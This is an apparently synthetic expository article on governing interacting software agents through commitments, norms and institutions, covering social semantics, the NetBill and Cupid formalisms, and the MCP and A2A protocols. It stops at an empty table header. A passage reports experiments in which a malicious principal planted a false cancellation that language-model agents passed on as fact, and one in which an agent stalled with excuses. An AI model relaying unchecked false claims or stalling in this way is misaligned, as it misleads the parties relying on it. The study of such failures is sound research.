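# Commitments, norms and situated institutions for governing interacting software agents

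## Software agents with different owners, and the problem of governing them

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions on behalf of a person or an organisation. For example, a factory's purchasing agent might decide when to reorder parts and from which supplier. Agents that interact with one another form a multi-agent system, and computer scientists have studied such systems for more than three decades. When the agents have different owners, no single designer controls them all, no owner can inspect the others' programs, and the owners' interests may conflict. Researchers have proposed governing these agents through public social facts, which any party can check from the agents' interactions. These facts include who owes what to whom, what the rules require or forbid, and what official standing an event has.

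### Agents, principals and their surroundings

The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) describes a multi-agent system as a decentralised system of autonomous agents, each representing a principal. On this account the system consists only of its agents, so there is no central program to inspect or correct. Each agent contains its principal's private decision making, such as a seller's price list or a buyer's rule for choosing a supplier, which few firms would want to show to a trading partner.

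A role is a part that an agent plays in an interaction, such as buyer or seller, and one agent may play several. Agents interact by sending messages that carry information. For example, a request names an item, and an offer adds a price. A protocol specifies which messages agents in given roles may send, and when. In a simple sale protocol, the buyer can accept or reject only after an offer has arrived, and the payment must match the offered price. A good protocol leaves the buyer's principal to decide whether to accept.

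Agents also act on tools and resources that have no autonomy of their own. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) calls these artefacts and places them in an environment that the agents share. An agent can observe an artefact's state and operate it. In the paper's running example, a vaccination campaign, the environment includes a cold store from which a robotic arm dispenses vaccine. In a sale, the environment would include the bank's ledger, the warehouse and the scanner that reads parcel labels.

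A system is open when agents built by different parties may enter and leave it and nobody can inspect all of its internals. The Web is the usual example. People use it across social contexts and jurisdictions, as Kampik and colleagues point out, and nobody can centrally control the agents on it. An open system is normally heterogeneous too, because the agents' developers chose different programming languages, data formats and methods of reasoning. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) conclude in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* that a developer must be able to write an agent without knowing how the others work, because in an open system the developer may have no way to find out.

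In a decentralised system, no single component holds the state or controls the interaction. Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Agents on the Web*, treat the lack of a single locus of control as an ideal shared by the Web and multi-agent systems. King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, work with a strict version called "shared nothing", in which agents have no common data store and can learn from one another only through messages. In their 2019 evaluation, Chopra and colleagues assume only that the network delivers nothing that wasn't sent and doesn't corrupt what it delivers. A message may still arrive late, out of order or never. Each agent therefore has a history of only the messages it has sent and received.

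Openness and decentralisation are separate properties, though they often occur together. A marketplace is open and centralised if any shop may join and the operator stores every order in one database. A company's fleet of delivery robots can be decentralised, with no common record, and still be closed to outsiders.

### A purchase with three owners

Most of the difficulties already appear in one small transaction between a seller, a buyer and a bank:

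1. The seller's agent offers goods to the buyer's agent at a price.
2. The buyer's agent accepts the offer and instructs the bank's agent to pay.
3. The bank's agent transfers the money to the seller.
4. The seller's agent ships the goods or, if it cannot, refunds the money.

If one firm had built all three agents, it could settle most disputes by reading its own code and database. Suppose instead that three firms built them, each for a different principal, and that they share only the message formats.

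Agents with different owners can misunderstand each other from the first message. Chopra and colleagues note in the 2025 work that a "quote" may mean either the last trading price on an exchange or an offer to sell. If the seller's agent sends quotes to report current prices, and the buyer's agent treats every quote as an offer it can accept, the buyer's side will record a sale and the seller's side will not, even though both programs are working as their builders intended.

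Silence is also ambiguous. A seller that has shipped goods and received no payment cannot tell whether the payment is late, the buyer never sent it, the buyer's agent failed to instruct the bank, or the bank refused the transfer. A more reliable network helps only in part, because it can resend lost messages but cannot make an agent send one.

The agents may also disagree about what they owe. King and colleagues describe a sale in which the customer pays an escrow service (a third party that holds the money until the goods have been shipped) and the merchant must ship within a fixed time of that payment. Once the customer has paid, the customer's records show that the merchant must ship. The merchant has no record of this duty because it has received no message about the payment, but the time allowed for shipping is already running. The same disagreement arises when the payment goes through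 a bank, unless somebody tells the seller about the transfer. King and colleagues add that agents without shared state may deadlock, for instance when the buyer's agent waits for goods while the seller's agent waits for money, or may observe contradictory messages, such as two prices for the same order.

A purchase can also go through without any technical fault and still be wrong. In the opinion piece *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the model's provider, the merchant, the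 platform that ranked the options or the payment company. Wagman writes that no rule currently determines which of them bears it, though existing procedures for card disputes may offer some remedy. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), the bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, which makes it hard for the bank to judge a dispute. AI agents cannot bear legal responsibility under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, so a claim has to be made against a person or company behind the agent.

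In the holiday case, unlike the earlier ones, the failure was mainly between a principal and its own agent. Public rules among the three agents cannot determine whether an agent interpreted its principal's wishes correctly, but they can establish what the seller and the bank were entitled to rely on, which is a large part of deciding who bears the loss.

### Debts, rules and official standing

A commitment is a relation between two particular agents in which one, the debtor, owes the other, the creditor, that something will come about, usually on some condition. Chopra and colleagues use commitments to define what accepting an offer means. By accepting, the buyer becomes committed to paying the price by a deadline if the seller delivers the item by a deadline. The confusion over quotes goes away once the specification states which message creates which commitment. Whether the buyer has kept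 the commitment then depends on the messages, not on what the buyer's program was trying to do, which the seller could not have seen.

Some rules apply to everyone who takes part. A marketplace may oblige every seller to refund a payment within fourteen days if it cannot ship, whoever the buyer is. Such rules are norms. They explicitly oblige, forbid or permit conduct, and an autonomous agent can break them. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that programming agents so that they cannot break norms misses what norms do in human society, where a norm's importance becomes apparent when somebody decides to violate it. Speed limits create expectations that make traffic manageable, yet people accept that someone driving a partner who is about to give birth to hospital will exceed them. A car that could not speed would prevent even this justified violation.

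Commitments and norms both depend on rules about what an event officially counts as. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, a football referee who says "foul" makes it a foul and changes the state of the game, but a player who says the same word does not. In the purchase, the same kind of rule makes an entry in the bank's ledger count as payment, but not a note in the buyer's own files. Institutions supply these rules, which specialists call constitutive. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example from a shared knowledge base, where text that passes review counts as validated knowledge. Much of the literature uses "institution" more broadly, and Kampik and colleagues define it as a coherent set of norms that somebody creates and evaluates as a unit. The two uses are compatible, because a marketplace's rulebook will contain both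 duties and the rules that say when those duties arise. For example, a duty to ship after payment can't take effect until a rule settles what counts as payment.

A situated institution is tied to the environment in which the agents act. Events in that environment activate the norms and show whether the agents have fulfilled or violated them. The seller's duty to deliver would end when the carrier's scanner reads the parcel at the buyer's door. A message from the seller's agent reporting the delivery would not be enough.

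### Where the ideas came from

Almost all of these ideas began outside computing. The philosopher J. L. Austin founded speech-act theory, which treats an utterance such as a promise as an action. It led in the early 1990s to KQML, a language for messages between agents that was developed in a US defence research programme. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Lawyers had long worked with contracts, powers and sanctions. The philosopher John Searle used the formula "X counts as Y in context C" to describe how institutions create facts. Charpenay and colleagues single out two economic accounts of institutions, one by Douglass North and one by Elinor Ostrom. Ostrom studied how communities develop and refine their own rules, and Jeremy Pitt and colleagues later formalised her principles for computational agents. The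 ideas entered research on multi-agent systems between roughly 1990 and 2000. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the governance of open agent societies to the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz described in 1995, which are constraints that a designer imposes on all agents while leaving them their local autonomy. Munindar Singh introduced commitments in the late 1990s to give messages a public meaning, and from 2001 Marc Esteva and colleagues developed electronic institutions, which keep the rules of interaction separate from the agents' internals.

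### Agents built on language models

For twenty years the problem was largely academic. As late as 2022, Kampik and colleagues wrote that industry had barely begun to adopt the field's programming tools, and that its communication standards had received little attention in recent years. Agents built on large language models have since made the problem practical. In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different vendors delegate tasks to one another. Two months later it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of shared software projects. A year after publication, more than 150 organisations supported A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. In a worked example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a planning agent hands a route to a vendor's agent that it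 has not dealt with before. A2A covers the messages between the two agents but does not describe what the vendor's agent does inside its own process. The older research assumed this kind of open, heterogeneous setting.

In June 2026 OpenAI and Visa announced that agents in OpenAI's products would be able to pay, in principle, at any of more than 175 million merchant locations, within spending caps and merchant restrictions set by the user (The Next Web, *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*). ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, still requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, because he sees an agent that needs approval each time as only a faster checkout button. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already uses cryptographically signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. These signatures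 prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly.

In the wider AI literature, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists commitments and institutions among four capabilities that cooperation needs, along with understanding and communication. Its discussion of commitment focuses on how an agent can make a promise credible when it would gain by breaking it. A commitment in the sense above is instead a record of what one agent owes another, and it stands whether or not the debtor ever meant to fulfil it.

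Dignum and Dignum compare what the older field offers with what agents built on language models have. In the newer agents, they mark norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled", and communication as ad hoc, through natural language. Signed payment mandates are a partial exception, because they state a permission explicitly. The complaint about communication is harder to dismiss. In their example, someone hopes to avoid a visitor, and that person's agent asks the host's agent whether it knows when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should give the time only if it already has it on file, but an agent that works from loose natural language may ask the visitor and give the original request as its reason. The older agent languages had separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find something out.

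## The case for specifying public meaning instead of internal states or message order

The rules for a sale between the seller's, the buyer's and the bank's agents could take several forms. A designer could describe what each agent must believe and intend when it sends a message, or could list the permitted messages in a fixed order. Another approach is to define what each message changes between the parties, so that accepting an offer, for instance, makes the buyer owe the price. Researchers who work on commitments and norms favour this approach for open systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

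1. Nobody can inspect an agent that belongs to someone else, so nobody can check a rule about what that agent believes or intends.
2. A rule that fixes the order of messages forbids behaviour that harms no one.
3. Autonomous agents can break rules, so a specification has to cover what follows when they do.
4. Therefore a specification should define the social state (the public facts about debts and rules) and how messages and other events change it.

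### Beliefs that nobody can check

The dispute about beliefs began with the first shared languages for agents. KQML gave agents message types such as "ask" and "tell". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later published a successor that drew heavily on Arcol, a language France Télécom had developed for one of its own systems. These languages have a mentalist semantics, meaning they define messages by the agents' mental states. In Arcol, an agent may "inform" another agent of something only if the sender believes it (the sincerity condition), the receiver does not already believe it, and the sender intends the receiver to come to believe it.

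Munindar Singh criticised this approach in 1998. Suppose the seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that the goods are in stock, and they are not. To show that the message broke the standard, the buyer would have to show that the seller's agent did not believe it. The buyer cannot see the program, and seeing it might not settle the matter, because most programs contain nothing labelled "beliefs" and two programs with identical lists of beliefs may still act differently. The buyer therefore has to take the designer's word that the program complies. Singh also pointed out that the conditions forbid some ordinary business messages. An agent that closes a negotiation by repeating the agreed price violates them, because it knows that the other side already believes the price is agreed.

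Singh's alternative was a social semantics, which defines a message by its public effect. A bidder at an auction owes the price even if the bidder never meant to pay. In the same way, a quote could commit the seller to honour the price for any buyer who answers in time. Anyone who holds the messages can check whether the seller did so, without seeing the seller's code. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many later approaches used a social semantics.

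Dignum and Dignum still defend giving agents explicit mental states (beliefs, desires and intentions), partly because such an agent can reason about what another agent needs to know. If two agents are booking flights for colleagues who want to sit together, one can work out that the other needs the flight and seat numbers. This is a good reason to build one's own agent that way, and Singh did not object to doing so, but it doesn't help the buyer check the seller's agent.

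Sincerity would not be enough even if someone could verify it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Vidushi Singh and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents scheduled meetings for professors and students. The models refused direct requests to lie, but when a malicious principal falsely told its own agent that the other party's earlier appointment had been cancelled, the agent passed this on as fact. The deception worked in every run when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30 per cent of runs when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8, although the researchers had refined the attack only on GPT-5.4. The sending agent had no reason to doubt its principal, so even a perfect test of its beliefs would probably have passed the message. A public rule about who may announce a cancellation would have given the recipient grounds to reject it.

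### Order that nobody needs

A strict protocol for the purchase might require an offer, an acceptance, a payment and a shipment, in that order. A buyer who likes the offer might pay immediately, but the protocol forbids this, so the seller's agent may refuse the money even though the seller would lose nothing by taking it. The protocol also forbids a seller who trusts a regular customer from shipping before the payment arrives. The three events after the offer can happen in six orders, and the strict protocol allows only one.

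The designer could add each harmless variant as a separate path, but the number of paths grows quickly as the transaction gets longer. If the specification defines acceptance as committing the buyer to pay, an early payment does what the commitment would have required, and the designer needs no extra path. Singh preferred sets of commitments to finite state machines (diagrams that list every state of a conversation and the messages allowed in each) because commitments leave room for exceptions.

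Some ordering is unavoidable, since a buyer cannot pay the offered price before learning what it is. Information protocols, explained in a later section, keep only ordering constraints of this kind. Rules about turns can also be useful where no information depends on them. In the scheduling experiments, two honest GPT-5.4 agents exchanged 162 messages on average to arrange one meeting, which should take only a few. They kept acknowledging each other's messages after booking it.

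Chugh and colleagues then moved the group meetings to a shared channel that delivered every message to all agents in the same order. This cut the number of messages 20- to 25-fold for GPT-5.4. But the groups with a Claude agent tended to succeed slightly less often than before, because agents wrote replies before seeing the latest message and so talked over one another. The researchers concluded that agents need shared norms about who may speak next, and about what. The premise therefore counts against needless ordering but not against turn-taking rules, which can themselves be norms that an agent can break.

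### What follows a breach

A list of correct message sequences does not help a buyer who has paid and received nothing, because the transaction no longer matches any of them. A specification of the social state still applies, and under it the seller owes the goods, or a refund once the deadline has passed. Designers can make some breaches impossible, for instance with an escrow service, but they cannot program another owner's agent to ship the goods.

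A specification can be incomplete even when no agent breaks a rule. In another of the scheduling experiments, a professor's agent had to arrange a staff meeting with several teaching assistants, and one assistant's agent answered promptly but always had an excuse. The task did not state how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. With three assistants in a group conversation, agents using GPT-5.4 agreed on a time in 90 per cent of runs when all were honest, but no run ended with a meeting booked when one assistant's agent stalled. In some of those runs, the professor's agent booked a time with those who were free, then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. A rule that two assistants are enough would have given the professor's agent grounds to keep the booking.

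### Laws that the programmer obeys

Agents with different programmers can also coordinate through constraints that every programmer builds in beforehand, without explicit norms at run time. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed this in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each with an action and a condition under which the law forbids that action. A useful law leaves each agent able to reach its goals whatever the others do within the law. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but a designer only has to do it once.

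Their main example is a set of mobile robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. If the robots cannot sense one another, a law can require them all to follow a single snaking route through every square. This prevents collisions, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may have to pass through almost 10,000 squares to reach the square just behind it.

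A better law is possible if each robot can see the squares next to it. The law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original. Traffic runs right on odd rows, left on even rows, down odd columns and up even columns. At junctions the first robot to arrive goes first, and robots on columns have priority in a tie. Inside each block, robots follow a prescribed route with waiting periods. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no collisions occur and that a journey of *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* in traffic, provided the robots are few relative to the size of the grid. A journey of *n* steps therefore takes up to about three times as long, a modest delay given that the robots need neither a central controller nor any negotiation.

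The robots don't need to represent the law or reason about it, because their programmers have already done so. New robots can also join without anyone reprogramming the old ones, so social laws suit systems that are open in this sense. But the proofs assume that every programmer obeys. This is reasonable when one organisation approves all the programs, or when nobody gains by disobeying, as with keeping to the right of a path. The assumption is unreasonable when a seller could keep both the money and the goods, and the proofs provide no remedy for a buyer who is cheated this way.

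### Norms as equilibria

Game theorists often treat a norm as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no one gains by abandoning while everyone else follows it. For example, everyone driving on the same side of the road is an equilibrium, whether that side is the left or the right. On this view, a norm needs no written rule because self-interest sustains it.

Honest trade can be an equilibrium too. Suppose the seller earns $10 on each order it ships, and would gain a further $90 by keeping the money and not shipping. After each honest sale the buyer returns with probability *δ*, but a cheated buyer never comes back. The expected profit from future orders is 10(*δ* + *δ*² + …) = 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Shipping is at least as profitable as cheating if this is at least $90, which requires *δ* to be 0.9 or more. A seller will therefore ship without a rulebook when its buyers are likely enough to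 return, but not when it expects never to see the buyer again.

The calculation assumes that the buyer can recognise cheating. The parties need to agree whether a late parcel counts as a failure to ship, and which record shows that the buyer paid. A written rule supplies these definitions. It also selects one equilibrium where several are possible, and newcomers can read it before they have learned local habits from experience. If a marketplace adds a fine *F* and catches cheats with probability *q*, then shipping pays even in a one-off sale as long as *qF* is at least $90.

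Game theory remains necessary, because a written rule will achieve little if every agent benefits from breaking it. Game theory can predict whether agents will follow a rule, but the agents and their principals still have to know what the rule is.

### Agents that can talk it through

Agents built on language models might not need predefined meanings. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of a travel agent who is told "Book a flight to Springfield" and asks which Springfield the customer means. A language model can ask such a question too. Two models could also agree in a sentence on what they mean by a "quote", whereas developers of older systems had to agree on a vocabulary in advance. This removes part of the case for fixed message types.

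It is less clear whether free conversation is reliable enough. In the group-meeting experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor and GPT-5.4 as three, five or seven assistants failed in all ten runs at each size. The professor's agent kept a separate context for each conversation and could not combine the replies. When the researchers gave each agent one context for all its conversations, success with seven assistants rose to 90 per cent. Most of the failure evidently came from how the agents handled memory and had little to do with language. Chugh and colleagues expect better models to help honest agents further, but expect attackers to improve as well.

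Even when two agents understand each other perfectly, a bank or an auditor who took no part in their conversation may need to know what they agreed to, perhaps a year after the sale. A chat of two hundred messages is a poor record of a debt, so the agents could negotiate in ordinary language and then record the result as an explicit commitment. This would keep most of the flexibility and give outsiders something to check.

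### What MCP and A2A specify

The two most widely used agent protocols leave the dispute about meaning unresolved. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools, data sources and reusable prompts. A2A connects agents to one another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task with an identifier and a state, the messages, and the artifacts that the task produces. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but this refers to negotiating formats such as text or files. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry substantive negotiation and conflict resolution, but notes that the A2A specification does not define them.

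The task states come closest to a public record of who has done what. They include "working", "completed" and "failed". "Rejected" means the agent has decided not to perform the task. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for tasks, an agent can declare this at the start or later, once it finds that it "can't or won't proceed". In the purchase, the seller's agent could take the money, work on the order for a week and then mark the task as rejected. The buyer would learn that no goods were coming, but none of the states would show whether the seller had broken a promise or owed a refund.

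Several studies published in 2026 compare such protocols more broadly. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) gave five specifications up to two points for each of six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12, and no protocol scored more than 2. A2A allows extensions that could fill the gaps, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for governance. The low scores are only indirect evidence about obligations, because the six functions concern group decisions, such as whether agents may modify a bank's systems, and two firms can trade without holding a vote. Kang and Diponegoro also treat the enforcement of norms as part of deliberation and voting and do not score it separately.

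Predoaia and colleagues compared the protocols by building the same system on each. One agent turned a written description into a software model, two others checked the result, and a fourth coordinated them. After running 30 prompts, they assessed both versions against seven requirements drawn from surveys and industry partners, including discovery of other agents, multi-turn conversations, and access control. A2A met six of them and MCP five. MCP failed on multi-turn conversations because it had no native way to track a task. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an official extension for tasks in the July 2026 revision, which qualifies that finding. None of the seven requirements concerns what one agent owes another.

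The larger surveys had similar findings. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 18 protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivering and formatting messages, but little for clarifying a request or verifying that an agent had understood it. Developers handle these tasks in prompts and custom code, which other firms can't see. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine protocols by features such as the kind of data they carry and whether they keep a record of the session. Its five dimensions do not include obligations, and it lists policy enforcement as a gap for further research.

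### Cost and uptake

The omissions may reflect what developers want. Specifying obligations takes effort, and industry has shown little interest in the older field's tools. Kampik and colleagues noted in 2022 that Jade, one of the field's well-known platforms, had its last release in 2017. Yuan and colleagues blame the limited adoption of earlier standards on rigid designs, the cost of maintaining formal vocabularies and poor compatibility with web services. Dignum and Dignum concede that their research community failed to communicate its work.

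Singh instead attributed KQML's failure to definitions so loose that projects developed their own dialects and agents from different vendors could not understand each other. KQML and FIPA both defined messages by mental states, so their history is weak evidence against social semantics. However, Kampik and colleagues' judgement covers the field's programming tools in general, and a better definition of a message does not by itself make developers adopt it.

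The experiment by Predoaia and colleagues gives some idea of how much overhead extra structure adds. Their A2A version took 1,898 lines of code, against 1,255 for MCP, and each delegation between two agents went through six stages instead of two. Explicit obligations would presumably add more. This overhead is hard to justify when one firm's agents are passing drafts among themselves, and some practitioners already use MCP between agents because they have it installed. It is easier to justify when the agents have different owners and a failed deal costs more than a specification, particularly if thousands of buyers and sellers can reuse the specification.

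Language models may also make specifications easier to write. For high-value tasks, Chugh and colleagues propose formal contracts that designers could analyse in advance for deadlocks and other faults. They leave open whether people or agents should write the contracts. If agents do, someone will still have to check that a contract commits each principal only to what that principal intended.

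## Commitments between agents

An explicit commitment must record who owes what to whom, and under whose rules. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) represents this as a four-place relation, C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*), in which the debtor *x* owes it to the creditor *y* to bring about the condition *p*. *G* is the context group, the organisation within which the commitment exists. If a seller on eBay owes a buyer a camera, the commitment is C(seller, buyer, eBay, the camera has arrived). eBay's rules apply to the sale, and eBay handles the complaint if the camera doesn't arrive. Singh also counts the group as an agent, so a marketplace can be a debtor or a creditor.

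The condition describes a state of the world that does not normally depend on what either party thinks. A seller that commits to delivering a working camera keeps the commitment by delivering one, even if the buyer dislikes it. A commitment to satisfy the buyer would be different, because its condition includes the buyer's state of mind. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. When a carrier commits to the seller to deliver a parcel to the buyer, the seller is the creditor and the buyer appears only in the condition.

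Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* distinguishes practical commitments, in which the debtor commits to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, in which the debtor vouches for a claim. Most commitments in a purchase are practical, but a seller that tells a buyer the goods are in stock makes a dialectical commitment and is accountable if they are not.

### Conditions and the life cycle

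Few sellers would commit to shipping whether or not anyone pays. Later work therefore includes the condition in the commitment relation. In C(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*), the debtor *x* commits to the creditor *y* that if the antecedent *r* holds, the consequent *u* will hold. A seller's offer becomes C(seller, buyer, the buyer pays 10, the seller ships the item). An unconditional commitment is the special case in which *r* is already true. The notation usually omits the context group.

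The "if" in a commitment is stronger than the one in elementary logic. In logic, "if the buyer pays, the seller ships" is true of any two strangers as long as the buyer doesn't pay, whereas a commitment exists only once something has created it.

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, describe the life cycle of a commitment with five terms:

- Created: the event that establishes the commitment has happened, for example the seller's offer.
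- Detached: the antecedent has come true, so the debtor now owes the consequent unconditionally.
- Discharged: the consequent has come true.
- Expired: the antecedent did not come true in time, and the debtor owes nothing.
- Violated: the antecedent came true, but the consequent did not follow in time.

Discharge can come before detachment, as when a seller ships before the buyer has paid. Expiry and violation depend on deadlines. If a seller commits to ship "at some point", nobody can show a violation, because the seller may still ship tomorrow. Chopra and Singh prove that a detached commitment ends in discharge or violation within a finite time if its deadlines for discharge are finite and are measured only from its own creation or detachment. A deadline of five days after the carrier confirms the booking would not qualify, because the carrier may never confirm.

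### Six operations

In the 1999 paper, Singh listed six operations on commitments.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into force | The debtor, for example by making an offer or taking on a role |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | The debtor, through the act that makes the condition true |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, subject to the group's policies |
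| Release | Ends the commitment without success or failure | The creditor or the context group |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The new debtor or the context group |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context group |

A debtor can create or cancel a commitment by saying so, but it usually has to do what it committed to in order to discharge it. If it committed to shipping goods, for example, it has to ship them, and announcing that they have left the warehouse is not enough. Assignment occurs in trade credit when a seller that needs cash assigns the buyer's debt to a finance company, and the buyer then owes the company instead.

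### Intentions, goals, obligations and promises

Older AI research used "commitment" to mean a single agent's attachment to its own plan, which is close to an intention. Researchers who turned to groups tried to define commitments between agents in terms of mutual beliefs and joint intentions. A mutual belief requires each agent to believe something, to believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that one agent can be committed to another without such a belief. For example, a buyer may suspect that a seller made an offer only to keep a rival away. The two then have no mutual belief that the seller will ship, but the buyer can still complain if it pays and receives nothing.

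Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that commitments between agents cannot be reduced to either party's mental state. Singh agrees, but the two disagree about how much a commitment depends on psychology. For Castelfranchi, a commitment exists only if the creditor wants the outcome, both parties know this, and the creditor has accepted the commitment. He sets these conditions partly to exclude threats, since an agent could otherwise "commit" to harming another.

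Singh replies that a merchant's offer binds the merchant at once, though the customer may say nothing for days and then simply pay. If the commitment began only with acceptance, the theory could not describe the merchant's position in the meantime. Where acceptance matters, the conditional form can express it. In C(seller, buyer, C(buyer, seller, goods, pay), goods), the seller commits to shipping the goods if the buyer first commits to paying on receipt. The one-sided definition is therefore the more useful building block, because it lets a designer require acceptance in some cases without requiring it in all of them. It does, however, allow unwelcome commitments, such as threats. The creditor can release the debtor from a threat, but the debtor may still carry it out.

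Goals, unlike commitments, are private, and an agent can be committed to something it has no goal of doing. In Singh's example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat aircraft is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all.

On Singh's account, a commitment always originates in something the debtor communicated. Its creditor can release or assign it, and it carries no moral weight of its own. Obligations in general, by contrast, may have no creditor, and a legislature can impose them on people who never agreed to anything. Singh's 1999 paper also reduced norms to commitments about other commitments, an approach that the section on norms discusses.

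Promise theory is also based on agents' autonomy. It dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a program for managing data centres. As Burgess (2026) explains in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, its basic rule is that no agent may promise anything on behalf of another. One agent promises to provide something, written +*b*, and the other promises to accept it, written −*b*. One agent influences the other only if both keep their promises, and only to the extent that the promises overlap. If a supplier promises up to 100 units a day and a shop promises to take up to 60, the shop will receive at most 60 a day.

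A promise in this sense gives the receiver no claim. Under Burgess's "downstream principle", the receiver decides whether to rely on a promise and is responsible for that decision. On this view, a buyer that pays and gets nothing should have planned for the failure and found a second supplier. This is sensible advice for whoever programs the buyer's agent, but it doesn't help a bank or a marketplace decide who should bear the loss of a payment already made. A record of commitments does, because it shows that the seller violated its commitment. The basic rule of promise theory is still a good test for commitment languages, and some rules for delegation fail it.

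### Flexible execution in the NetBill protocol

NetBill, an early protocol for selling software over the Internet, has eight steps in a fixed order. The customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts it, and the merchant delivers the software in encrypted form. The customer then sends an electronic payment order. The merchant forwards this order and the decryption key to an intermediary, which transfers the money and returns a receipt containing the key. Finally, the merchant passes the receipt to the customer.

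Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, point out sensible variations that the fixed message order forbids. A merchant might advertise by sending an unrequested quote, or send software on trial and expect payment later. A customer in a hurry might accept without asking the price. To allow these variations, Yolum and Singh keep the messages but define each by its effects on commitments.

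They write the definitions in the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects. It describes the world through fluents, which are properties that can change over time. Once an event has initiated a fluent, the fluent holds until another event terminates it. Yolum and Singh treat commitments as fluents. C(*x*, *y*, *p*) is an unconditional commitment, and CC(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) is a conditional one, under which *x* will owe *q* once *p* holds. Three rules govern them:

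1. If C(*x*, *y*, *p*) holds and an event makes *p* true, the commitment ends.
2. If CC(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) holds and an event makes *p* true, the conditional commitment ends and C(*x*, *y*, *q*) begins.
3. If CC(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) holds and an event makes *q* true, the conditional commitment ends and nothing replaces it.

A run of the protocol is complete when no unconditional commitment remains open. An agent may start with any message whose preconditions hold, and a planning program can work out which further steps would complete the run.

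Suppose sending encrypted software commits the merchant to supplying the receipt, with the decryption key, if the customer pays. A merchant that sends a trial copy unasked creates CC(merchant, customer, pay, receipt). When the customer pays, the second rule turns this into C(merchant, customer, receipt), and when the merchant sends the receipt, the first rule discharges the commitment. The run is complete after these three messages. It is also complete if the customer never pays, because nobody owes anything and the customer has only an unreadable file. If the customer pays and receives no receipt, the open commitment shows that the merchant is at fault.

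The rules respond only to events that happen while a commitment holds. Suppose a customer pays first and then sends an acceptance that commits it to paying. Because the payment came before the commitment, the first rule never applies and the record shows an unpaid debt. A designer who anticipates this case can add a precondition to cover it. Cupid avoids the problem by working out the state of each commitment from the whole history of events.

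### The purchase with deadlines

Cupid is a language for specifying commitments over the events in an agent's database, such as messages sent and received. Each stage of a commitment's life cycle corresponds to a query, so a seller can ask which of its commitments are detached and which it has violated. Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025) use Cupid in *Azorus* to specify a purchase between a seller, a buyer and a bank. Two of the commitments run from the seller to the buyer.

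| Commitment | Event that creates it | Event that detaches it | Event that discharges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfferCom | The offer | A transfer of at least the price, less than 5 time units after creation | Shipment, less than 5 units after detachment |
| RefundCom | The offer | The violation of OfferCom | A refund of at least the payment, less than 2 units after detachment |

A time interval in Cupid includes its first moment but not its last, so the limits are strict. Suppose the seller offers an item for 10 at time 0, the bank transfers 10 at time 3, and the seller fails to ship.

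| Time | Event | OfferCom | RefundCom |
|---|---|---|---|
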